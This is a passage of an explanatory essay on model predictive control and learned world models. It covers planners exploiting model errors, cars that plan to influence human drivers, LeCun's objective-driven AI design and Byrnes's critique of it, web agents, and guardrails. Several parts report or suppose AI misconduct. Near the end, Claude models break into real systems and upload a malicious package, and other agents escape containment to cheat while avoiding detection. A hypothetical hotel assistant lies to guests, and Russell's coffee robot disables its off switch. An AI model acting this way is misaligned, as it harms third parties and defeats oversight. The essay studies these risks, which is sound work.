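| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Retraining on the planner's proposals helped on one of three tasks and never matched the cross-entropy method. Agrawal and colleagues think this is because more data left the score as uneven as before, with many false low points where a gradient search could get stuck. Adversarial training made the score smoother, and it matched or beat the cross-entropy method on all three tasks in about a tenth of the time, without needing a simulator.

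They also found that the cross-entropy method hardly exploited the model on PointMaze, a maze task where Tian and colleagues likewise saw no lost problems. But the same method with the same kind of model lost half of the solved problems on Wall, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

Many researchers train several models and penalize plans on which the models disagree, as BCOOLER did with its ten networks at the cooling plants. When Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five models, success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, well short of the 0.76 from their own check. If all five models learned from the same wrong labels, they would have shared much of the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a stricter method, MOReL, which treats poorly known outcomes as dead ends so that the planner avoids them. MOReL also depends on recognizing which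 outcomes are poorly known.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also points out that safety limits on outcomes depend on the same forecasts. An optimizer may even favour plans whose harm the model underestimates, since the underestimate lets them pass those limits.

### Why linear MPC leaves less to exploit

A linear model can be badly wrong, but its errors are regular. If the tank's model underestimates the heater's effect by half, it does so at every temperature and power. No particular sequence of heater settings makes the forecast far too good. The optimizer already finds the exact best plan under the model, so a faster computer or a longer search can't make it exploit the model further.

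The plans are often smaller too. The tank's plan has three numbers, and a typical industrial controller has no more than 20 inputs, while a PushT plan has 50 numbers. But the olefins controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey had 283 inputs, so size can't be the whole explanation. The shape of the problem and the plant tests used to build the model probably matter more.

Using a convex optimizer does not by itself make a learned model safe. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested planners that replace the learned model's problem with a series of simpler convex ones. Predicted reward exceeded actual reward for every planner, by similar amounts, whether it used convex steps, random sampling or both. Much of this gap was expected, because the terminal value had been trained to give optimistic estimates. The paper found no evidence that combining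 convex steps with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

Linear MPC also has a milder version of the problem when it calculates its own targets. If profit is linear in temperature and power, the most profitable steady state is nearly always at a limit, and a small error can move the target from one limit to another. Suppose energy for the tank now costs $5 per kilowatt, exactly what the heat earns. A controller that keeps re-estimating the heater's strength from noisy data might get 0.51 one hour and 0.49 the next. At 0.51 a kilowatt appears to earn $5.10, so the best target is 40 degrees. At 0.49 it appears to earn $4.90, so the best target is to let the tank go cold. Both targets make almost the same profit, so choosing the wrong one costs little directly, but the tank would swing between them.

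### Robots that plan with world models

Despite these problems, planning with a learned model works on real robots for simple tasks. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model trained on a large collection of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. An MPC loop used the model and the cross-entropy method to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The arms reached a position shown in a picture in every trial. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and they picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%.

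The experimenters gave the system a good deal of help. For picking and placing, they gave it separate pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished task. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well. They also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unlike the training data. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

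*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Meta, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot and gave the planner only a picture of the finished task. On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked and placed one in 27%. The pick-and-place figure isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2's, because V-JEPA 2 had pictures of the intermediate steps. Planning several steps ahead takes a few seconds on a cluster of processors.

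Planning generally improved as the models grew, but only if their training matched how the planner would use them. Zholus and colleagues first trained the models to forecast two steps ahead from their own outputs. Smaller models then often beat larger ones when a simulated arm had to reach around an obstacle. After training on ten-step forecasts, the larger models were reliably better.

They also ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns a written instruction directly into actions without searching. It succeeded at 53% of the pick-and-place trials but none of the lifts. The comparison is rough because $\pi_{0.5}$ had extra training on data from the same robot setup, but planning with a world model is not yet the best method for every task.

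Changing how the model represents a scene may help as much as making the model bigger. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) forecasts a scene as a set of separate objects instead of a grid of image patches. It succeeded in 86.1% of 108 robot-arm test cases, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of V-JEPA 2. When the task was to place an object, Slot-JEPA succeeded 76.7% of the time and V-JEPA 2.1 never did.

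## Controlled systems that include people

Unlike the cups and blocks that these robots handle, which move only when something pushes them, people respond to what a controller does and to what they expect it to do next. Researchers have applied MPC to systems that include people, especially other drivers, and these applications fall somewhere between refinery control and general AI.

Replanning still helps when the controlled system includes a person. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes an online experiment in which 234 people worked with a simulated robot on a shared route-planning puzzle. The robot's crude model assumed that people would carry out their half of the best joint plan, which they often didn't. But the pair finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each stop the person made than when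 it kept to its original plan.

### Planning around another driver's reply

Self-driving cars have typically treated other cars as moving obstacles, forecasting their paths and staying out of the way. Dragan points out that such a car may never merge on a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave the car a forecast in which the other driver reacts to the car's actions. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), includes this work and describes it in detail.

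The car uses MPC to plan its steering and acceleration over a short horizon. The planner forecasts the other driver's actions by modeling that driver as an optimizer too. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of five features: staying away from the road's edges, keeping to the middle of a lane, driving near the speed limit, pointing along the road and avoiding collisions. Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

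In principle the driver may also be planning around the car's plan, which is planning around the driver's, and so on. Solving that game takes far too much computation, and people don't reason this way in everyday traffic. Sadigh assumed instead that the driver picks the best reply to the car's plan and treats that plan as fixed:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

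Here $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the planned actions of the robot car and the human driver, $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards over the horizon, and $x_0$ is the current state of the road. The optimization is nested because scoring any plan for the car requires first solving the driver's optimization problem. In the experiments in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning this way took about four times as long as planning with a simple forecast of the driver.

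Suppose a driver would like to go at 30 metres per second but also wants to match the speed of the robot car in front:

$$R_H = -(u_H - 30)^2 - (u_H - u_R)^2$$

The driver's best speed is then halfway between 30 and the car's speed. Now suppose the car's reward favours driving at 30 itself and also favours slowing the driver:

$$R_R = -(u_R - 30)^2 - u_H^2$$

If the driver is forecast to stay at 30 whatever the car does, the last term is the same for every plan, so the car drives at 30. If the forecast includes the driver's reaction to the car, the best plan under the same objective is to drive at 18, which slows the driver to 24.

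The planner finds such plans by following the gradient of its reward, which has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The part before the plus sign is the direct effect of the car's action on its own reward. The part after it is the effect that goes through the driver: how much the driver's action matters to the car, multiplied by how far the car's action shifts it. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle sets that last factor to zero. Sadigh calculated it from the fact that the driver's reward is flat at its highest point:

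$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

In the example this is $-(-4)^{-1} \times 2$, or one half, so the driver slows by half a metre per second for each metre per second that the car slows.

### What the car did to ten drivers

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people who had held a driving licence for at least two years. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered only ordinary driving, such as keeping up its speed and avoiding collisions. The other condition added a reward for having some effect on the human driver.

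| Effect added to the reward | Manoeuvre the planner found | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| The driver slows down | Pull in front of the driver | Drove more slowly |
| The driver moves left, or right | Block two lanes out of three | Moved towards the open lane |
| The driver crosses a junction first | Back up slightly | Went first more often |

All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match the planner's model exactly, and results from ten people in a game-like simulator are weak evidence about drivers in general. Sadigh lists the short horizon, the single human driver and the need for more emphasis on safety among the limitations.

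Nobody programmed the manoeuvres. The planner had no rule about reversing at junctions and no representation of signalling. But the researchers had specified the effects they wanted, so the influence itself was no surprise in these three tests.

The more worrying case is an objective that doesn't include the driver. Sadigh and colleagues report that the car also merged in front of people just to reach its own goal faster. In their poster, a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind instead.

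Suppose a car loses 4 seconds by merging behind another driver and 1 second by merging ahead, and a near-collision adds a penalty of 100. If the forecast is that the driver will keep going, merging ahead has a total penalty of 101, so the car merges behind. If the forecast is that the driver will brake, merging ahead has a total penalty of only 1, so the car merges ahead. This second plan works by making the other driver brake, even though the objective contains only the car's own time and safety.

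Forecasting people's reactions weakens the protection that a refinery controller gets from its short list of inputs. The car sets only its own steering and acceleration, and clipping would hold both within their limits. But the people whose reactions are forecast become indirect inputs, and the optimizer will use them whenever that improves its objective. Adding the operator's cut-off rule to the model had the same effect in the tank example.

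### Probing, persuading and the limits on both

A driver who is looking at a phone may not brake for another car. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) have the car test how a driver responds. The car keeps a probability for each driving style and earns extra reward for actions that should reduce its uncertainty. For example, it edges towards the next lane, where an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on. It also inches into a junction. These actions identified drivers' styles significantly better than passive watching did.

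It is a small plant test on someone who hasn't agreed to it. The main safeguard was that the objective kept the ordinary driving reward, including the penalty for collisions, alongside the reward for information. Sadigh set the balance between the two by trial and error.

Later planners are explicitly designed to influence people. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) uses branch MPC, which plans for several possible reactions at once, to persuade a driver at an intersection to adopt the intention that the car's planner is designed to bring about. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) combines probing and influence in an MPC loop that runs ten times a second and plans 4 seconds ahead when merging or 6 at a junction. The method is meant to produce safe, cooperative outcomes. Its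 tests consisted of 500 runs of each situation with simulated drivers who reacted predictably.

Real drivers may not react that way. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) found no sign that anyone had checked two of the most common driver models against natural driving for use in such controllers. One of these models was the kind Sadigh used, which has a reward learned from recorded driving.

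The limits in Sadigh's planner concern crashes. The penalty for coming too close is a soft constraint, and none of the five features measures the other driver's lost time or alarm. Sadigh also searched for ways the driver model could fail, and found human actions that stayed within a learned error bound around the model but led to a collision. Tightened limits, as in tube MPC, would guard against such errors, but a car that allowed for everything a driver might do would go back to waiting behind the other car.

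### People adapt to the controller

A valve can stick or wear out, but it doesn't learn, so it responds to a command in the same way whether a cautious operator or an aggressive optimizer sends it. But a driver who has encountered a hundred self-driving cars may have learned that they always stop when another driver doesn't yield, and may no longer brake for them.

In the merging example, suppose 99% of drivers brake when the engineers fit the model. Merging ahead then has an average cost of 2, compared with 4 for waiting. If experience with robot cars lowers the share of drivers who brake to 95%, the true average cost of merging rises to 6, but the controller still forecasts 2. Replanning may correct an individual merge, because the car can detect within a fraction of a second that the driver isn't braking, but it doesn't stop the car from starting the next merge on the same false forecast.

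In the experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people met a robot car 30 times in each of two settings, a highway and an intersection. All three planners influenced drivers successfully at the start, so you can't tell from early success which kind of planner will keep working. People may also change how they treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), people steered robotic cars over the internet, and automatic safety systems in the cars could erode the drivers' ordinary habit of taking turns giving way.

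Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past economic data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's behaviour depended partly on the old policy and will change with the new one. This goes beyond the trouble with closed-loop records, where a proper plant test could reveal how the tank worked because the tank itself stayed the same. When the system includes people, the results of even a perfect experiment can go out of date once the controller starts using them.

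A forecast can have this effect without any optimizer. Suppose a bridge has a 30-minute delay, and an app starts to publish forecasts. Every minute of forecast delay puts off enough drivers to shorten the real delay by half a minute:

$$\text{delay} = 30 - 0.5 \times \text{forecast}$$

The app's model, fitted to the old records, forecasts a 30-minute delay, and the actual delay is 15 minutes. After refitting, it forecasts 15 and the delay is 22.5. With more refitting, the forecast settles at 20, where it matches the delay. If drivers responded more strongly, so that each forecast minute removed 1.2 minutes of delay, the forecasts would keep swinging between 30 and 0. Refitting the tank's model has no such effect, because the tank's behavior doesn't depend on the forecast itself.

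Perdomo and colleagues named this subject performative prediction in 2020. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they call a forecast performatively stable if it is right about the outcomes of acting on it, as is the case at 20 minutes. That paper also gives an example from finance, where traders' use of the Black-Scholes-Merton option-pricing formula helped make it true. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a predictive model as an intervention on the people it describes, so conditional forecasts learned from earlier records may not hold afterwards.

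*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the largest possible error. Suppose each pupil's chance of passing becomes whatever their school announces. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all be calibrated, but 50% would have the largest errors for individual pupils. If a developer kept whichever predictor had the smallest errors after release, one that made everybody fail would score as well as one that made everybody pass. This selection process would favour forecasts that push people towards predictable outcomes, even though the predictor would still contain no goal.

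### When influence is ordinary

The obvious reply is that drivers influence each other all the time, and a car that never did so could hardly use a busy road. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a driver who starts to nudge into a lane so that the cars there slow down.

Some influence helps the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. People tend to take the mug with whatever grip is comfortable at that moment, and may have to twist an arm later to put it down. The robot therefore holds the mug so that the comfortable grip also works for placing it on the shelf. The mathematics is the same as for the car, except that the reward is the person's comfort. In another of Dragan's examples, a robot arm exaggerates its path to the right so that people can tell sooner which bottle it is reaching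 for.

A system can also influence people through an open offer. Sadigh describes a pricing scheme for self-driving taxis that learns how riders trade money against delay, then sets the prices of different routes to reduce congestion. Riders see the price and the delay and can still choose the expensive route. But they can't see how the scheme learned what prices would change their choices, and a company could use the same method to charge each group as much as it would pay.

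So the objective has to distinguish cases that a forecast of behaviour alone would treat alike. One possibility is to count the burden on the other person. If braking delays the driver by 2 seconds, merging ahead causes a total delay of 3 seconds and is still better than waiting. If braking delays the driver by 5 seconds, the total is 6 and the car should wait. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the driver's delay, and counting only seconds leaves out any fright the driver feels.

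Designers could also require that a plan stay safe if the person doesn't cooperate. The car could edge over only if it can still return to its lane when the other driver hasn't braked a moment later. Like a terminal set, this requirement ensures that a safe option remains. It prevents a collision with a driver who refuses to yield, but it doesn't limit how much the car can pressure drivers into yielding.

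Deception is harder to rule out. A car might edge into a lane because it means to enter, or only to make the driver there drop back. The second movement misleads the driver, but if both slow the driver equally, an objective that scores only speed and distance gives them the same score. It would need a term for the difference between what the driver believes and what the car will do. Dragan's work on readable movement models people's beliefs, but the robot has to infer them from a theory of how people interpret motion. No instrument on the car measures those beliefs, so feedback can't correct that part of the model as directly as a thermometer reading corrects a tank's temperature forecast.

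## General predictors and open-ended actions

A self-driving car can influence other drivers only by steering and changing speed. An AI system that writes messages, runs programs and spends money can affect people in far more ways than anyone can list in advance. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes building such general systems on the MPC loop and expects the loop to help make them safe.

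### The objective-driven design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model forecasts how a sequence of actions would change it. A cost module scores the forecast, a short-term memory stores states and their scores, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. A configurator adjusts the other five modules for each task. The actor carries out the first action or the first few, then the cycle repeats. LeCun writes that this is essentially MPC, except that the machine learns its world model and cost function.

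Part of the cost function stays fixed. For a forecast state $s$, the cost is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The $IC_i$ are intrinsic costs, which designers hard-wire. LeCun's examples include pain, low energy reserves and the suffering of nearby people. Learning and outside interference must never change these terms, or the machine's behaviour could drift. The $TC_j$ are trainable terms that forecast later intrinsic costs, much as TD-MPC2's value function forecasts later rewards. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. LeCun warns that adjusting the intrinsic costs in complicated ways could make the machine's basic drives hard to control.

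In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) splits the score into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every forecast state, including the intermediate ones. LeCun calls this "identical to Model Predictive Control (MPC)".

The full design plans at several levels. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level minimizes the distance to Paris, the next minimizes the distance to the airport, and the lowest plans how to get down to the street and into a taxi. A refinery's control stack also passes targets down, but engineers decided what each of its levels would control. LeCun's 2022 paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals.

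LeCun also applies the design to conversation. The system would plan an abstract representation of its whole answer, with guardrails for factuality, toxicity and style, and a language model would then turn the representation into words. He writes that minimizing these costs gives guarantees. Any such guarantee would cover only the representation that the optimizer scored, and the language model could still introduce errors in the text.

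The design was much the same by April 2026, when LeCun lectured at Brown University. In his slides, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of MPC, and to use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the trainable costs when a plan doesn't turn out as forecast.

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building these systems and has reportedly raised $1 billion. The lecture slides list "controllable and safe" among the company's aims, and give healthcare, manufacturing and defence as possible uses. One example, learning a model of a jet engine from its thousand or more sensors, is close to traditional MPC. A more ambitious example is a universal method for modelling any complex system, including the human body.

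AMI has no operating record to compare with a refinery's. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase". For now, the safety case rests on the design and on laboratory experiments such as V-JEPA 2.

### The case for safety by design

LeCun's case starts from a criticism of language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

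$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded in 2023 that nobody could make such models factual or controllable without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Language models have since become good at writing long programs and proofs, which would be almost impossible if both assumptions held. LeCun acknowledges in his 2026 slides that AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

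A better argument for the design, which doesn't need the formula, is that a planner would apply its guardrails to every plan it considered, including plans for requests that nobody foresaw. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2024) sums this up as safety "By design, not by fine-tuning". Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, but people can ask endless questions that no example covers. LeCun and Manyika discuss this long tail of prompts, where a seemingly very capable system can suddenly give nonsense. Good behaviour learned from examples might fail there too. A planner, by contrast, would forecast harm before acting, and engineers could add a guardrail without retraining the world model. They could also have the planner prepare for the worst of several forecasts instead of the average.

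In his 2023 slides, LeCun proposes finding the right objectives through trial and error in sandboxes (isolated test environments). He also points out that people already design objectives for human and superhuman entities by making laws. However, legislators keep amending laws as people find loopholes, and judges interpret them in cases nobody anticipated. A fixed cost function would need some equivalent, such as people replacing it between versions of the system.

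### Penalties, constraints and shortcuts

In a February 2026 post that appears in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that such a system must, by construction, fulfil its goal and abide by its guardrails. Whether it must abide by them depends on how they enter the optimization. In the 2023 slides, the guardrails are terms in the total that the planner minimizes, which makes them soft constraints.

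Suppose a hotel's AI assistant chooses the plan with the fewest penalty points, and each empty room adds 1 point. An honest email to past guests would leave 40 rooms empty. An email falsely claiming that only two rooms are left would leave 10 empty, but the guardrail adds 20 points for the lie. The honest plan totals 40 points and the dishonest one 30, so the assistant lies. Doubling the guardrail's weight raises the dishonest total to 50 and makes honesty the better plan. But if the same emails went out for a chain with ten times as many rooms, the honest plan would total 400 points and the dishonest one only 140, even with the doubled weight.

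A hard constraint would forbid the lie however much it would improve the objective. But it would also bring back infeasibility, because almost any email has some small forecast risk of misleading someone. Designers would have to set a limit on that risk, and the assistant could choose emails that reach the limit.

The 2022 design has another gap. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the system train a fast policy to copy the planner's choices. This policy picks actions directly from the state, without using the world model or the cost function. When this policy chooses the actions, the system depends on behaviour learned from examples, which the guardrails were meant to replace. The planner could check each choice, but that would lose some of the speed.

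LeCun's 2023 slides list unsolved problems with the design, including learning the cost modules, planning with inaccurate world models, and avoiding bad plans in uncertain situations.

### Writing the cost function

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the first of those problems should come before all the others. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module to make a very capable system kind or controllable.

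Some of LeCun's suggested terms would make a system harder to control. A system penalized for a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Byrnes argues that removing that penalty wouldn't be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference.

LeCun suggests including terms for kindness that make the system respond to people's joy, praise and pain, but doesn't explain how to measure them. Byrnes imagines engineers training a network on people's ratings of video clips for these qualities, then freezing it. A system might score very well by keeping people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, since they would be in company, free of pain and full of praise. It might also find strange images that the network wrongly rated as happy. The trainable costs add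 another learned judgement that a search could exploit.

One reader objected that the cost module would take its input from the world model's representation, not from raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help, but said the representation keeps changing as the world model learns. For example, a frozen guardrail could penalize a number in the representation that rises when someone is in pain. After more training, that number might represent something else, and the guardrail would then penalize the wrong thing. A limit on the tank's temperature doesn't have this problem, because 40 degrees means the same thing after engineers refit the model.

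A commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning until people and safety modules could keep up, perhaps so that the model changes little in any five-year period. That would be hard to reconcile with AMI's aim of building systems that adapt quickly. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changing the architecture to meet Byrnes's objections.

LeCun had already faced a version of the argument in a 2019 exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off, and it has a button that disables the person, the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without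 safeguard terms. That answers Russell's example, but not Byrnes's question of how to write safeguard terms that remain effective under a powerful search.

The two also disagree about how much time there will be to fix mistakes. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports LeCun's view that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly take over, and that developing AI with suitable standards is safer than building jets. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is equally relaxed about that risk.

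In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, which criticizes AMI Labs among other efforts, Byrnes (2026) replies that seeing bad behaviour is different from knowing how to fix it. For decades, researchers have watched search algorithms exploit badly written objectives. One program learned to win a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by playing moves so far away that its opponent's software crashed. Programmers could patch such tricks because the program could act only on the board and they could always respond to what it did. Refinery engineers have a similar advantage over an MPC controller.

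Byrnes also considers penalizing plans unlike anything in the training data. This would stop some strange plans, but also original ones, which are the main reason to build such a system. Byrnes expects disappointed developers to lower the penalty until the problem returns. Plant operators have an easier choice because a refinery can be profitable without leaving familiar conditions.

Byrnes's most alarming predictions concern systems that nobody has built, and Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists. There is good support for the narrower point that MPC shows an optimizer can follow an objective engineers have written down, but gives little help in writing an objective for kindness.

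### Tools, services and predictors without goals

Other researchers would rather remove or reduce the optimizer's control over actions. Karnofsky's tool AI, which only advises a person, is one example. Commercial pressure works against this approach, as described earlier, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will also become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time, whereas a tool relies on people for those choices. If Branwen is right, keeping a person in the loop makes a system less capable as well as slower.

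In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, budget and time limit. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another might look for weaknesses in them, and people would choose which design to build. This would restore several of the conditions in which MPC works: a short list of actions, a limited horizon and a target set from outside. But it would give up some of what a single general system offers. Someone could still connect the services into a loop that measures, plans and acts, just as connecting a model and an optimizer to a heater produced a controller with a goal.

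*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor without a goal, called "Scientist AI", that forms theories about the world and answers questions with probabilities. Its training would reward explaining the data well, regardless of what happens after someone acts on an answer. People could use it to check an agent by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

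It is hard to keep such a predictor from becoming part of an agent. Anyone who asked it to forecast the results of thousands of plans and carried out the one with the best forecast would rebuild the predictor-plus-optimizer system. Its answers would also influence the people who read them, as the traffic app's forecasts changed the delay on the bridge. Bengio's approach therefore depends on how people use the predictor as well as how they train it.

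In a February 2026 post, LeCun calls his recommendation "the exact opposite" of Bengio's. He agrees that language models are unsafe, but blames their lack of objectives, since they only imitate the people who wrote their training text. The MPC precedent doesn't settle this dispute, because the tank's equation is harmless alone, as Bengio would expect, and the controller follows its stated objective, as LeCun would.

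### The loop on web pages

Language models already run a version of this loop. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model proposes several actions on a web page, such as clicking a button or typing into a box. For each action, the model describes what would probably happen next and scores how far that result would advance the user's task. The system carries out the action with the best score, then repeats the process on the page that actually loads.

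An agent can't reliably undo a purchase or a sent message, so it can't always try an action on the real site and go back if it fails. Predicting the result first avoids many of these trials. On VisualWebArena, a set of test tasks on copies of websites, WebDreamer succeeded about 24% of the time, compared with about 18% when the same model chose actions directly. A search that tried out actions on the sites reached about 26%, so prediction achieved most of the gain.

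Language models' forecasts aren't always good. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), Chae, Kim and colleagues asked language models which of two web pages would follow an action, and the models did little better than chance. Training a separate model on the changes between pages made its forecasts more useful for choosing actions.

Later systems extended the idea. *WebEvolver* (2025) uses a learned model of websites both to generate practice runs and to look ahead, and reports a gain of about 10% over earlier self-improving agents. *SimuRA* (2025) raised success on a flight-search task from 0% to 32%, and planning with a world model did up to 124% better than having the language model write its plan directly.

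Looking further ahead remains difficult. *R-WoM* (2025) found that language models were fairly good at recognizing the next state of a computer screen but much worse at working out a whole procedure. Giving them relevant tutorials improved results by up to 25%. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could call a separate simulator. Some used it less than 1% of the time, and access to it sometimes made performance worse.

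These systems have the structure of MPC but few of its safeguards. In WebDreamer, the objective is progress on the user's task, with no separate constraint to protect other people. The same language model proposes actions, forecasts their results and scores them, so misreading the page can affect all three. The page may also contain text that someone wrote to mislead the model about what an action will do, a risk that a heated tank's controller doesn't face from an inflow of cold liquid.

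### What limits a sentence

The tank's heater can add only so much heat in one step, whatever the controller calculates. Text has no comparable unit for limiting its effect. An operator could limit the hotel's assistant to 20 emails a day and 100 words per email, but one short email could still reveal a guest's home address or accept a ruinous contract. The effect depends mostly on who reads the email and what they do next. Limiting the length of code has the same problem, since a command that deletes a database can be shorter than one that searches it.

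Some limits carry over from model predictive control to AI systems. A bank can cap an assistant's spending at $100 a day, and that cap works even if every forecast is wrong. Developers can give the assistant permission to read files but not delete them. These limits work best when the list of permitted actions is short and specific. An assistant that can run any program or write to anyone may be able to take actions that the designers left off the list.

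Software also has to enforce the boundary, and people can misconfigure that software. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes other recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection.

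The Claude models were trained agents rather than explicit planners. They had no separate guardrail that scored a world model's forecasts, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well LeCun's guardrails would work. According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the rogue agents. That fairly describes the misconfiguration, but it also shows how much depended on a software setting, whereas no configuration error can raise the maximum output of a 10 kW heater.

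An explicit planner might have done better if it had weighed the evidence that the systems were real. But a guardrail against harming real companies works only if the planner's state estimate treats the companies as real. If the planner had accepted the testers' description, it would have forecast zero harm, and the guardrail would have allowed the attack.

### Harm without a thermometer

An insulin controller gets a new glucose reading every few minutes. The hotel's assistant cannot directly measure whether an email has misled someone. Some guests may complain weeks later, and others may never find out they were misled. But the assistant can count bookings within the hour, so feedback corrects its forecasts of sales much faster than its forecasts of harm.

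A guardrail against deception therefore has to be another forecast. Developers might train a network on emails that people have marked as honest or misleading, and use it to score each draft before the assistant sends it. This is a sensible precaution, but the temperature forecast used for the 40-degree limit can soon be checked with a thermometer, whereas this network has to estimate the harm itself from examples that reflect the judgement of whoever marked them.

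A small error rate can matter a great deal when an assistant searches over many drafts. Suppose the network catches 999 of every 1,000 misleading emails, and the assistant considers 5,000 misleading drafts, all of which would sell more rooms than any honest one. About five will pass, and if the network's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The assistant then sends the most profitable draft that passed, which is misleading. With the same network, an assistant that wrote only one draft would be much less likely to send a misleading email.

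Human review, like a separate trip in a plant, helps because it doesn't share all of the network's mistakes. However, a person can't check thousands of messages a day very carefully, and a draft chosen by a search for persuasive wording may persuade the reviewer too.

### When the plan moves the camera

The planner may also be able to affect the measurement itself. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that uses cameras and many mechanical controls to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the cameras would show after each sequence of control settings, and a planner searches for a sequence whose forecast video looks good to people.

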